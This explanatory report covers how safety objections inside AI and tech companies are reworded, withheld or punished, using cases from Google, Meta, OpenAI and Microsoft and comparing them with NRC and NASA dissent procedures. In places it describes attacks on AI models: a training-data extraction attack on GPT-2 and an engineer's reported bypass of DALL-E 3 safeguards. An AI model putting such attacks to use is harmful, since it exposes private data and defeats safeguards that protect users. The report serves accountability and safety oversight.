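# How internal safety objections at AI developers are suppressed, altered and detected

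## What a safety objection is and how it can disappear

A safety objection is a statement by someone inside an AI developer that a system, test, release or document is unsafe or misstates a risk. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test their own models before release and write the public account of the results, called a system card or safety report. Outsiders see little of the work behind it. An engineer who ran a test and thinks the published account of it is wrong may therefore know something that no regulator or customer could find out alone. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study of how the state might govern such companies, describes whistleblowers as one way to uncover misconduct and systemic risks.

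A safety objection may concern one number in a table or a company's whole business. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, describes staff who doubt that their employers can safely release their unreleased models. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Anthropic replied that a model can be dangerous even if nobody outside the company uses it, and that it may delay or withhold a release even when doing so is costly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

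Nothing in that exchange shows suppression. People at the company disagreed about risk, and the company answered. It is harder to establish what happens to a particular objection after someone makes it, including who reads it and whether they see the objector's own wording or someone else's.

### From a chat message to the safety report

In an invented case, an engineer is testing whether a new model can break into computer networks. The official test allows ten minutes per task, and the model completes 4 of 50 tasks. When she reruns the test with an hour per task, it completes 19. The draft safety report gives only the first result and concludes that the model would be of little use to an attacker. She complains in the team's chat, and over two weeks the complaint moves up through the company. Taking an objection to a higher level is usually called escalation. It can go from manager to safety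 committee to board, and as a last resort to a regulator or the public.

| Stage | Wording at that stage |
|---|---|
| Engineer's chat message | "We can't publish this. With an hour per task it solved 19, not 4. The conclusion is wrong." |
| Manager's note to the safety committee | "One engineer suggests that longer time limits may affect the cyber scores." |
| Committee minutes | "Cyber testing: minor caveats on method. Approved." |
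| Slide for the board | "Pre-release testing complete. No blocking issues." |
| Published safety report | "The model solved 4 of 50 tasks." |

Nobody in this chain lied, and everyone could defend their line as a fair summary of the one above it. But a director who reads the slide has no way of learning that the figure 19 exists.

A usable record would keep the objection's original words, author and date at every step, along with each decision, who made it and why. The manager would forward the engineer's message with the summary. The committee would record who judged the caveat minor and why. It may have had good reasons (perhaps defenders would cut off a real attacker within ten minutes), but the board cannot learn them from the word "minor".

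The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets an employee who disagrees with a document formally decline to agree to it, which it calls non-concurrence (NRC, 2020). The employee fills in the first part of a form with the reasons, the likely effect on the agency's mission and any alternative, and signs it. The supervisor then signs to confirm having read and considered the objection. A coordinator drafts a summary of the issues, sends it to the objector to mark up, and enters the agreed version with the date of agreement. In the invented case, getting the objector's agreement to the summary would have stopped the drift when the objection reached the manager.

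The coordinator must explain the outcome so that "an independent reader can understand the basis for the decision", and must give reasons even if the agency changes nothing. A senior manager, normally one above the person who will sign the document, signs the form. If the document goes to the commissioners, the form goes with it as an enclosure. The managers must sign, but they have to explain themselves only if the employee ticks a box asking for a written evaluation. A separate NRC directive, on objections to positions already in force, states that employees keep their right to take safety concerns to the inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress whether or not they use the internal process.

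NASA, the US space agency, came to a similar arrangement after bad experiences. Its *Dissenting Opinions* acknowledges mishaps and tragedies in which decision-makers never heard people's technically sound differing views. Under NASA (2023), a team member can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or raise a Formal Dissent. For a Formal Dissent, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on and each side's position, and present them to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency. An authority that overrules a lower one, or rejects a dissent while an appeal is pending, must explain why to the person who raised the issue and to those higher up.

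These rules apply to public agencies, and they state only what should happen. The NRC revised its directive partly in response to a 2018 study of reprisal among its staff.

AI developers also have internal reporting channels, and their public descriptions focus on whom an employee may tell. OpenAI (2026) lists a manager, HR, Compliance, Legal or an anonymous Integrity Line, and says certain issues may reach the board's Audit Committee. Companies' survey answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) differ widely on deadlines. OpenAI and xAI reported none for acknowledging or resolving a concern. Google DeepMind reported seven days to acknowledge a concern, thirty to give an update and ninety to reach an outcome, with a right to escalate the concern above the investigators if they miss those dates. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that staff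 can report pressure to suppress safety concerns, while xAI listed only breaches of law.

Answers of this kind, like most outside ratings, establish that a reporting route exists on paper. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft 75% for its "speak-up culture" and quoted one sentence from Microsoft's own framework as support. That sentence promises reporting channels, optional anonymity and protection from retaliation.

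### Six ways to lose an objection

The hypothetical objection reached every level but still disappeared because people reworded it. Objections can also disappear in five other ways, which leave very different evidence.

Some safety objections are never written down. An engineer may see a problem, remember what happened to a colleague who spoke up, and say nothing. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the condition behind this silence a chilling effect: a reasonable perception among staff that management suppresses or discourages concerns, or that raising one will bring reprisal. Investigators then have little to find, though former staff may talk, an anonymous survey may help, and sometimes a test has an obvious flaw that nobody commented on. Objections that staff do act on can also leave little trace. An NRC employee may ask to be removed from the list of people agreeing to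 a document. The agency then deletes the name from the official copy, though the supervisor must tell the signatory about the disagreement.

Some engineers object aloud, in a meeting without minutes. This leaves only a calendar entry, perhaps some private notes, and the participants' memories, which will differ. At NASA, a dissenter must specifically ask for a disagreement to be recorded for it to count as a Formal Dissent. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) distinguishes this from informal dissent, a well-reasoned disagreement in the ordinary course of work, which can become formal after consultation and documentation. An engineer who speaks up but doesn't ask for a record has therefore not made a Formal Dissent.

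If the objector writes and nobody answers, the evidence is better because there is a dated message with no reply. It is still not conclusive, since someone may have replied in person. Some replies also don't address the objection. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about weak security were told only about the schedule, that testing had to move fast to meet release dates.

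Rewording can be detected only by comparing both versions. Earlier drafts, tracked changes, comment threads and the author's own copy can all preserve the original wording. Without any of these, the reworded text looks like the original. For example, the file would appear complete to an auditor who received only the committee minutes from the invented case.

A company can also leave the objection intact but withhold it from those who are supposed to check its work, such as a regulator or a third-party evaluator (an outside body that examines a developer's models, records or safety practices). It can redact a document, which means removing material before others read it. Readers can see from a black bar that something is missing, but they get no such sign when the company never hands over a document. The company can also claim legal privilege, the rule that communications made to obtain legal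 advice need not be shown to a court or outsider. In American litigation, a party that claims privilege must normally describe what it is withholding so that the other side can contest the claim. An evaluator working under a contract gets such a description only if the contract provides for one.

It therefore matters which department receives concerns. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises OpenAI's channels for running through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint. This arrangement might also make it easier to claim privilege, although sending a message to a lawyer does not by itself make it privileged. At the NRC, the general counsel must agree before the agency releases a form that contains legal advice, but this veto covers only discretionary release, and the form stays in the agency's records either way. *Embedded Assessments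 for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators who work inside a developer take concerns first to a senior safety employee, then to an independent oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to government. It concedes that the channels outside the company may be difficult to establish while such assessments remain voluntary.

Finally, management may hear the objection and punish the person who raised it, so that other engineers stay quiet. Retaliation means punishing an employee for raising a concern, as distinct from disciplining them for another reason, and the motive is hard to prove. The NRC's definition includes threats and withheld benefits as well as dismissal, but the same directive lets a supervisor pursue an unrelated personnel action against someone who has objected. The evidence is circumstantial: how soon the punishment followed, what earlier performance reviews said, and whether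 colleagues who did the same thing kept their jobs. Some company policies are more specific than others. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Google DeepMind said its policy explicitly bars every listed form of retaliation, including blacklisting and lawsuits, while xAI chose "none of the above". OpenAI disputed the question's wording and answered that its general ban covers dismissal, demotion and pay cuts.

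The deterrent effect of a dismissal on everyone else is even harder to document, because fewer complaints afterward could mean that people are afraid or that somebody fixed the problem.

### Overruling is not suppression

Any organisation that builds things has to be able to hear an objection, answer it and go ahead, since otherwise every employee would have a veto. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who have formally objected to a decision must still carry out their assigned work on it. One completed form, NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process*, concerns an assessment of a planned type of nuclear plant. The employee "continued to non-concur" on at least part of the document and asked the agency to make the record public. Anyone can now read that there was an objection, even though the employee did not get everything they wanted.

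Editing can be legitimate too. If the model had found its answers from the earlier attempts during the engineer's hour-long runs, the figure of 19 would be wrong, and removing it would be a correction. Publishing the 50 tasks in full might give attackers instructions, and describing the testing software might reveal trade secrets. OpenAI's policy distinguishes raising a concern from revealing such secrets, which it prohibits except where the law protects the disclosure.

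Most of these cases can be distinguished from suppression by asking whether the company preserved the objection in its author's words, whether the person who made the decision saw it, and whether that person recorded a reason at the time. The invented committee fails at least the last two tests. It would pass all three if the manager had attached the original message and the minutes had included the name of whoever decided and this entry: "Hour-long runs reused earlier answers. A clean rerun gave 5 of 50. We keep the official figure." The published sentence, "The model solved 4 of 50 tasks", would be the same either way, so nobody can tell from the safety report alone whether the objection was suppressed.

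The same problem can arise under the NRC's rules. If an objector eventually agrees, the official document should not show that anyone objected, but the form recording the objection stays on file. An investigator who has the document but not the file could mistake a resolved disagreement for a deleted one.

A firm can pass these tests and still have acted badly, since it can keep complete records of a reckless decision or record a pretext as its reason. A firm can also fail without meaning to hide anything. A small company whose chat software deletes messages after thirty days, for example, will fail the first test. Failure is therefore grounds for asking to see more, but intent needs separate proof.

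### Why the known cases cannot give a rate

Outsiders mostly learn of internal objections when someone leaks, sues or leaves. Financial Express' *Not nearly careful enough* reported that David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, had resigned by the time the public heard his view that the company was not careful enough. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Mills depended on people willing to talk to a reporter. No such story appears when a manager resolves an objection informally, or when the person who raised it is frightened into permanent silence.

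Counting public scandals can be a badly misleading way to compare how often companies suppress objections. In a hypothetical example, staff at one company raise 1,000 objections in a year, managers suppress 10 of them (1%), and 5 of those 10 leak. At another company, staff raise 100, managers suppress 20 (20%), and only 1 leaks, because people there are more afraid. Newspapers report five scandals at the first company and one at the second, even though the second suppresses objections at 20 times the rate.

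The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for better protection of insiders, looked at six whistleblowers whose identities are public. All six tried internal channels before going outside, and in every case some change at the company followed. AIWI limits this finding to named cases and public information. The six cases are weak evidence that going public works in general, because whistleblowers whom everyone ignored are less likely to become known.

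Calculating how often developers suppress safety objections requires a count of the concerns staff raised and what became of them. When AIWI published its *Call on AI Companies*, five of the six developers it tracked had not made their whistleblowing policies public. Its rating covered only openness, not the quality of the whistleblowing systems or any past retaliation. *Call on AI Companies* argues that without the policies and figures on outcomes, the public cannot assess whether these systems protect anyone, and employees cannot compare employers. For the same reason, the number of known cases at each developer is no basis for ranking them.

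## How research was reworded or withheld at Google, Meta and OpenAI

Researchers at Google, Meta and OpenAI have accused their employers of interfering with studies that could embarrass the company. Some say that lawyers or managers reworded a study, and others say that the company was reluctant to publish. Meta also faces allegations of deletion, which can mean either cutting a paragraph from a draft or destroying the only record of a finding. Comparing drafts can reveal rewording. An unpublished study may be intact on a company server, but nobody outside knows to ask for it. If someone destroyed the record, a witness may be the only evidence left.

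The evidence is uneven. Reporters saw drafts and emails from Google, judges have read some of the disputed messages from Meta, and the account of events at OpenAI comes mainly from four anonymous people.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

In 2020 Google added a round of checks to its existing review of scientists' papers, which looked for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (Dave and Dastin, Reuters, 2020) reported that the company asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up certain subjects. Three employees told Reuters that the policy began in June. The new checks covered dozens of "sensitive topics", including face analysis, the categorisation of people by race or political affiliation, China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's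 own services.

The reason given on an internal web page was that seemingly inoffensive projects were increasingly raising ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. This is plausible, since a study that finds racial bias in a product could lead to a lawsuit, and a company would want its lawyers to hear of it before the newspapers do. But lawyers and publicists have a duty to protect the company, and this policy brought them in before the research began. If a researcher gives up a project at that stage, there is no draft to compare with a published paper.

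A senior manager reviewing a paper shortly before its publication in the summer of 2020 told its authors to "strike a positive tone". The paper was about recommendation systems, the software that chooses what a YouTube user sees next. The manager added that they should not hide from the real challenges. Taken alone, the message could be an ordinary request for balance.

A draft that Dave and Dastin saw raised concerns that recommendation systems can promote disinformation and unfair results, offer too little diversity of content and lead to political polarisation. The published paper says that they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". Both statements could be true, since a system's effects depend on how its designers tune it, but the second leaves out what worried the authors. The draft had also mentioned YouTube, and one of the researchers later told reviewers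 that the authors had removed all references to Google products.

The published paper did not credit the Google researchers either, and Reuters could not find out why. An outsider looking for altered Google papers might therefore have missed this one.

In another paper, on software for understanding a foreign language, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to, according to one source. A careful reader can still infer the mistakes from the published text, which mentions in one place that the authors used Google Translate and in another that they had to "review and fix inaccurate translations".

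Four staff researchers, including senior scientist Margaret Mitchell, said they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of harm from technology. Mitchell said that blocking publication for reasons inconsistent with good peer review would be censorship. Google declined to comment on the story. Jeff Dean, its head of research, had said that month that Google researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI development in a year. Reuters found three altered papers, which would be a small share of that output, but there is no reason to think it found them all.

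### The "Stochastic Parrots" dispute

Mitchell and Timnit Gebru led a team of 12 on AI ethics at Google. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper usually called "Stochastic Parrots". "Stochastic Parrots" argued that AI which mimics human language could disadvantage marginalised groups. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish it. Google said it had accepted her resignation and sped it up.

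Explaining Google's objections to Gebru's paper, Dean said that it dwelled on potential harms without discussing the work under way to address them. He returned to the subject at a staff meeting in February 2021, a recording of which Reuters heard. *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reports that he used research on the environmental costs of technology as an example, and called it a problem to cite data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better statistics and Google's efforts to cut emissions. Gebru defended the citation and said that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the same source.

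If a figure really is wrong by a factor of a hundred, a reviewer should object to it, but the usual remedy is to correct it or print the rival estimate next to it. An error in one figure would not by itself justify the much bigger step of ordering the whole paper withdrawn, which is what Gebru describes. Dean's complaint about balance is weaker than his complaint about the number, because authors can reasonably disagree about how much space a paper on harms should give to remedies.

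Reuters could not determine whether the paper went through the "sensitive topics" review, though people often cite the dispute as an example of that review. Gebru, who is Black, also accused Google of reviewing her work differently because of her identity, and told colleagues in an email that there was "zero accountability" for improving the company's culture, as Fortune (2020) reported. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting her.

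Google fired Mitchell the following February (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). Google said it fired her for moving electronic files outside the company. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Both accounts can be true, which makes it hard to tell whether the firing was retaliation or discipline. Companies have good reasons to forbid employees to take files home. But an employee who expects a record to be changed has an equally good reason to keep a copy outside the company's control, and doing so gives her employer grounds to dismiss her.

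A version of "Stochastic Parrots" appeared online in January 2021 despite Google's attempt to keep it unpublished. It omitted the company's name and listed a "Shmargaret Shmitchell" among the authors. Mitchell said through a lawyer that her name was removed from the paper on Google's orders.

At the February staff meeting Dean conceded that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing", and said he had asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. Teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess a project's risks and help its authors through the reviews. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said it would be in use by the end of June and that most papers would need no extra vetting. Ghahramani told staff that Google had to get used to the discomfort of research critical of itself. Google declined to comment on the meeting.

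These changes would help scientists find out whether a paper needs special review, but they do not settle who has the final say on its text during that review. Dastin and Dave do not mention any right for authors to have their disagreement with an edit recorded, like the right the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its staff.

### One paper, word by word

The best documented case of rewording at Google concerns a 2020 paper by Carlini, Tramer and ten colleagues. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* showed that someone who can only send queries to a language model can make it reproduce passages from its training data. The researchers recovered hundreds of passages word for word from OpenAI's GPT-2, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses, and others consisting of computer code or chat conversations. The attack worked even on text that appeared in only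 one training document.

Dave and Dastin had described this paper in December 2020 without naming it. A Google employee called its review a "long-haul", with more than 100 email exchanges between researchers and reviewers. The material the authors extracted included a page from a Harry Potter novel. A draft explained how such leaks could infringe copyright or break European privacy law, according to a person familiar with the matter, and the authors removed the discussion of legal risks after the company's reviews.

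In February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, the first author, emailed hundreds of colleagues about edits by company lawyers, which he called "deeply insidious". Dastin and Dave saw the email, which lists the changes the lawyers required. Readers of the published text would find some of these changes much harder to suspect than others.

| Edit, according to Carlini's email | Could a reader of the published paper suspect it? |
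|---|---|
| "concerns" became "considerations" | No. It looks like an ordinary choice of word. |
| "dangers" became "risks" | No. "Risks" is the usual word in technical writing. |
| References to Google technology removed | Hardly. A reader might ask why Google staff tested OpenAI's model, but there are innocent answers. |
| The finding that AI leaked copyrighted content removed | Perhaps. An expert would expect a paper on word-for-word copying to discuss copyright, and might notice if it did not. |
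| "breach" and "sensitive" removed | No. A text gives no sign of the words it once contained. |

The authors released the paper on 14 December 2020 and revised it on 15 June 2021, both after Google's lawyers had finished their review. Comparing the two public versions can show what the authors changed between those dates, but it can reveal one of the lawyers' edits only if the authors later reversed it.

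That may have happened in one sentence of the abstract, the summary at the head of the paper. The original wording survives in a copy by Schneier, in *Extracting Personal Information from Large Language Models Like GPT-2*:

- **First version:** "For example, we find that larger models are more vulnerable than smaller models."
- **Revised version:** the same sentence, with "Worryingly" in place of "For example".

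The finding is the same in both versions. In the first, the authors present it as one example among others, while in the second they say it is bad news. It was bad news for anyone who planned to build larger models and train them on private data.

Carlini had complained by email that when academics call something "worrying", a Google lawyer makes them change it "to sound nicer". Four months later, a form of that word appeared in the abstract. The authors may well have been restoring wording the lawyers had removed, or they may have first chosen the word in June, perhaps because of the dispute. The revised file is more than twice the size of the original, so they probably made many other changes too. Determining which explanation is right would require the draft from before the review, ideally with its version history, which would show who made each change.

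*Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020), Google's blog post announcing the research, appeared a day after the paper and uses the lawyers' preferred word, "considerations", in its title. But the text describes leaks from training data as a possible "concern for all large language models". Either nobody applied the rule to the blog, or the lawyers objected to "concern" only in certain places.

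Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It said it had no problem with the subject, but had found some legal terms used inaccurately and edited the paper thoroughly as a result. This is a plausible explanation for "breach" and "sensitive", which have particular meanings in privacy law, but not for "concerns" and "dangers", which are everyday words. It also doesn't explain why the lawyers would remove a finding about copyright when they could have corrected the terms that described it.

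Another possible motive, which Google did not offer, is legal protection. A lawyer may fear that someone suing the company will quote the word "dangers" in court. An edit made for that reason protects the company whether or not the original word was accurate.

### Meta's lawyers and the crime-fraud exception

A dispute about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, centres on similar advice from its lawyers to change research. The research was about teenagers on social media and users of virtual reality headsets, not AI models. But the courts had to decide whether a company can keep such advice secret, and the same question could arise over an AI developer's safety tests.

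The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law, in a case about the mental health of teenage users. Meta handed over documents in discovery, but in 2025 it took four of them back, saying they were covered by legal privilege. All four were messages in which Meta researchers told each other what the company's lawyers had advised. They dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a related group of federal lawsuits.

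Attorney-client privilege exists so that clients will speak frankly to their lawyers, who can then talk them out of breaking the law. The crime-fraud exception removes this protection when a client uses the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. If a manager asks a lawyer whether the company may delete a damaging test result, and the lawyer tells her that this would be illegal, the conversation stays protected. If she instead asks how to delete the result without investigators noticing, a court can order the company to disclose the conversation.

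Under the District's law, the side that wants the messages must show probable cause to believe that the client consulted the lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and misused the lawyer's advice or services. Probable cause means reasonable grounds, which is far less than proof. The exception also covers other misconduct that is fundamentally at odds with a fair contest in court.

Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read the four documents in private and ruled against Meta in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025. In two of them, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their research that showed Meta knew teenage users were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators might use those parts. The third described the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on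 harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about a presentation for executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed its lawyers' advice in order to obscure its possible liability.

Williams added in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had done so. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. The denial doesn't contradict what Williams found, because a researcher can follow a lawyer's advice to cut a finding from a report while the earlier draft stays on the server.

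In a 2021 interview, a senior Meta executive had denied that the company commissions research and then hides it. The District argued that Meta could not say this in public and then withhold documents that suggested otherwise. Williams also rejected this argument, holding that a general public statement does not waive privilege because it does not disclose any particular legal advice. A company can therefore publicly deny hiding research and still withhold its lawyers' messages about that research.

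### Other courts disagree

In January 2026 Williams refused to reconsider, saying that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). A week later a federal judge in California reached the opposite conclusion about the same four documents (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*).

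The California judge agreed that privilege does not protect a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence, or to alter it so that nobody can recover the original, but he found that this had not happened. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) goes through his reasoning document by document. Two documents dealt with possible changes to a study proposal, which the researchers did not make in the end. Another was about redesigning the study after discussions with the lawyers. The researchers did change that paperwork, but earlier versions were still in Meta's archive. The presentation slides also changed after lawyers suggested edits, and Meta had kept the older slides.

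The judge let Meta keep the lawyers' messages secret but ordered it to hand over the versions from before and after the advice, so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed. Meta had not previously produced several of the older versions. The judge relied on Meta's assurance that they existed and said his ruling would have no basis if they did not.

Three days after the federal ruling, a state judge in Los Angeles similarly held that privilege covers advice on what to research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, provided that nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) quotes the passage.

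The two business groups wrote their brief to support Meta's attempt to have the District's highest court overturn Williams's rulings. They argue that lawyers routinely review drafts for good reasons, such as when an employee has presented a personal guess as the company's conclusion. They say no company can safely ask for legal advice if any advice that makes a lawsuit harder to win counts as misconduct. They also complain that Williams refused to look at sworn statements from Meta employees that the California court had considered.

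A lawyer's edit can make a document more accurate. But a lawyer may write "take this out, it creates risk" about either an unfounded guess or a sound finding that is damaging, so an outsider needs the original text to judge which was removed. The California approach provides that text if the company has kept it. The District's approach also provides the lawyer's reasons, but it reduces confidentiality more.

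On 16 July 2026, the DC Court of Appeals denied Meta's petition for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order from a higher court to a lower one, which would have made Williams withdraw her rulings. The judges could grant it only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used its lawyers to further a fraud, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). They found no adequate basis to conclude that it did. This is much weaker than a finding that Williams was right, and no court has found that Meta destroyed the research on teenagers.

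### The virtual reality research

In 2025 whistleblowers alleged that Meta had deleted or restricted records of its research on children in virtual reality. These claims are separate from the four documents, and the rulings on teenagers' research do not settle them. Part of the dispute has reached court, where four states suing Meta wanted Jason Sattizahn, a former virtual reality researcher, to testify that the company's in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta objected that its lawyers' communications with him were privileged.

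Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in August 2026 to block his testimony outright, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She said she would not protect what "a lawyer with a business hat on" had told him to change. In her view, a lawyer's comments on research in progress are mostly business advice, which privilege does not cover. She did protect one document that contained only a lawyer's legal opinion, and promised to judge the other documents one by one.

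She said the change to the research is not necessarily secret, even where the lawyer's message is. If a researcher wrote report A, and the company published a revised version, A1, after a privileged conversation, the researcher could still tell the court what was in A.

This may be more useful than the crime-fraud exception to anyone trying to reconstruct an altered study, because the states would not have to show that Meta or its lawyers did anything wrong, only that the lawyers were giving business advice. But other courts may not follow Gonzalez Rogers. The judge in Los Angeles had restricted Sattizahn's testimony in a similar case, and Gonzalez Rogers herself doubted that research on virtual reality was relevant to a trial about social media.

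Meta agreed in September to a $17.1 billion settlement with 29 states over social media addiction, according to Law360's *In re*, which tracks news about the federal litigation. Lawyers for individual plaintiffs were still asking for an independent official to check Meta's claims of privilege.

### OpenAI's economic research

WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reported in 2025, citing four anonymous sources, that staff saw the company pulling back from certain economic research, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. According to Landymore's summary of the report in *Closed Book*, OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing work on AI's possible harm to the economy.

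The economist Tom Cunningham, one of the two who left, did so in September after concluding that it had become difficult to publish high-quality research. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes that phrase from WIRED's sources. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED. He now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

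Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in an internal memo that WIRED obtained. He argued that OpenAI had to lead responsibly and take responsibility for the outcomes. Briefly's short summary, *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, reports that the company also said it had hired a chief economist and widened its economic research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society.

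Both statements could be true, because a company can hire more economists and cover more subjects while publishing fewer unwelcome results. "Difficult to publish" could mean that an executive stopped a finished paper, that reviews dragged on until the authors gave up, or that the team stopped proposing certain studies. Only a stopped paper would leave a complete text that someone could later release. A company that publishes mainly good news about jobs can give the public a false idea of the risk, even though unwelcome findings about jobs aren't safety objections in the narrow sense of warnings about a particular system.

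A company can skew the published evidence by choosing which papers to release, without changing a word of any of them. Suppose its economists complete ten equally good studies, five finding that AI destroys jobs in some occupation and five finding that it creates them. The company publishes four of the favourable studies and one of the unfavourable ones. Every published paper is accurate, but a reader who counts them will think 80% of the evidence is favourable when the true figure is 50%.

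Old drafts would not reveal this, because nobody altered anything. An outside reviewer would need a list of the studies that the economists proposed or began, with the date and reason for each decision to publish, delay or drop a study. Medical researchers keep public registers of clinical trials for a similar purpose. Cunningham's team did publish some of its work, since METR's *Tom Cunningham* credits him with co-authoring research on how people use ChatGPT, but a list of publications cannot show how much of the team's work was published.

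## A Microsoft engineer's warnings about an image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, tested an AI image generator in his spare time in late 2023 and decided that it was unsafe. He then spent three months looking for someone who would deal with the problem. Because he kept copies of what he wrote, outsiders can follow his complaint more closely than most, although largely from his side.

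The generator was DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, had built the model into its own products, including Copilot Designer. Jones did not help develop Copilot Designer, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024), and he found many of its faults by typing in requests as any customer could. He therefore knew less than an engineer with access to unpublished test results, but anyone could check those findings the same way.

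Jones made two different complaints. In December 2023 he reported a way around some of the safeguards meant to stop DALL-E 3 from producing harmful images. By February 2024 his main complaint was that Copilot Designer put harmful content into pictures even when the user hadn't asked for it. Jones (2024), in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, gave the example of the prompt "car accident", for which the tool once drew a woman in only her underwear kneeling in front of the car.

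### Three months of escalation

Jones's letters, and his answers to the technology news site GeekWire, give most of the sequence.

| Date | Channel and recipient | Answer | Surviving public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | Report to his managers, then to Microsoft's "Report It Now" security system | Security staff closed the case the same day and suggested OpenAI's website | The reply, as Jones quoted it to GeekWire |
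| 9 December | Submission through OpenAI's website | None, according to Jones | Jones's account; OpenAI says it investigated his report |
| 14 December | Open letter to OpenAI's board on LinkedIn; Jones also told his managers | His manager passed on a demand from the legal department to delete it | Jones's copy of the text |
| December to January | Repeated requests to Microsoft for an explanation | None, according to Jones | Jones's account |
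| 30 January 2024 | Letter to two US senators, a congressman and Washington state's attorney general | Public statements by both companies; later, a meeting with Senate staff | The letter |
| 14 February | Post on an internal Microsoft forum | More than 70,000 views, but Copilot Designer stayed available | Jones's copy of the text |
| Various dates to March | Emails to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI; a meeting with a senior leader for Copilot Designer | The leader said that the office did not forward such reports to his team | Jones's account |
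| 6 March | Letters to the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a committee of Microsoft's board | The FTC confirmed receipt; Microsoft issued a statement | Both letters |

On 1 December, the person handling the ticket told Jones that the team monitored Microsoft's own network and accounts for cyber threats, and that his report seemed to affect neither. The reply ended, "I am proceeding with case closure." It may have described the team's job correctly, but the team closed the ticket when it could have transferred it to colleagues who dealt with AI products, and Jones had to start again elsewhere.

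He addressed the LinkedIn letter to OpenAI's three named directors and to Microsoft, which had an observer on OpenAI's board. He asked OpenAI to withdraw DALL-E 3 until it had reviewed and probably retrained the model, and wrote that the vulnerability was still open that morning. By his account, his manager told him to delete the letter immediately, without waiting for the lawyers' email explaining why, which never came.

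Microsoft may have had a defensible reason. Security researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before announcing it, and Jones had given OpenAI five days. But his letter did not explain how to exploit the flaw, and he suspected that Microsoft wanted to avoid bad press.

The evidence for the legal department's demand is second-hand, since it consists of Jones's account of what his manager told him. He did repeat it in signed letters to lawmakers and to Microsoft's own board, which was in a position to check. In the statements that GeekWire and Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content* printed, Microsoft neither confirmed nor denied it. (Thurrott dates the LinkedIn letter to January, but Jones's letters put it on 14 December.)

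Deleting the letter kept it from the public for less than seven weeks, because Jones attached the text to his letter of 30 January, which GeekWire published in full. The deletion did not affect the ticket of 1 December or any emails about it inside Microsoft. Outsiders did lose the original page, with its date and readers' comments, so they can no longer easily check Jones's copy.

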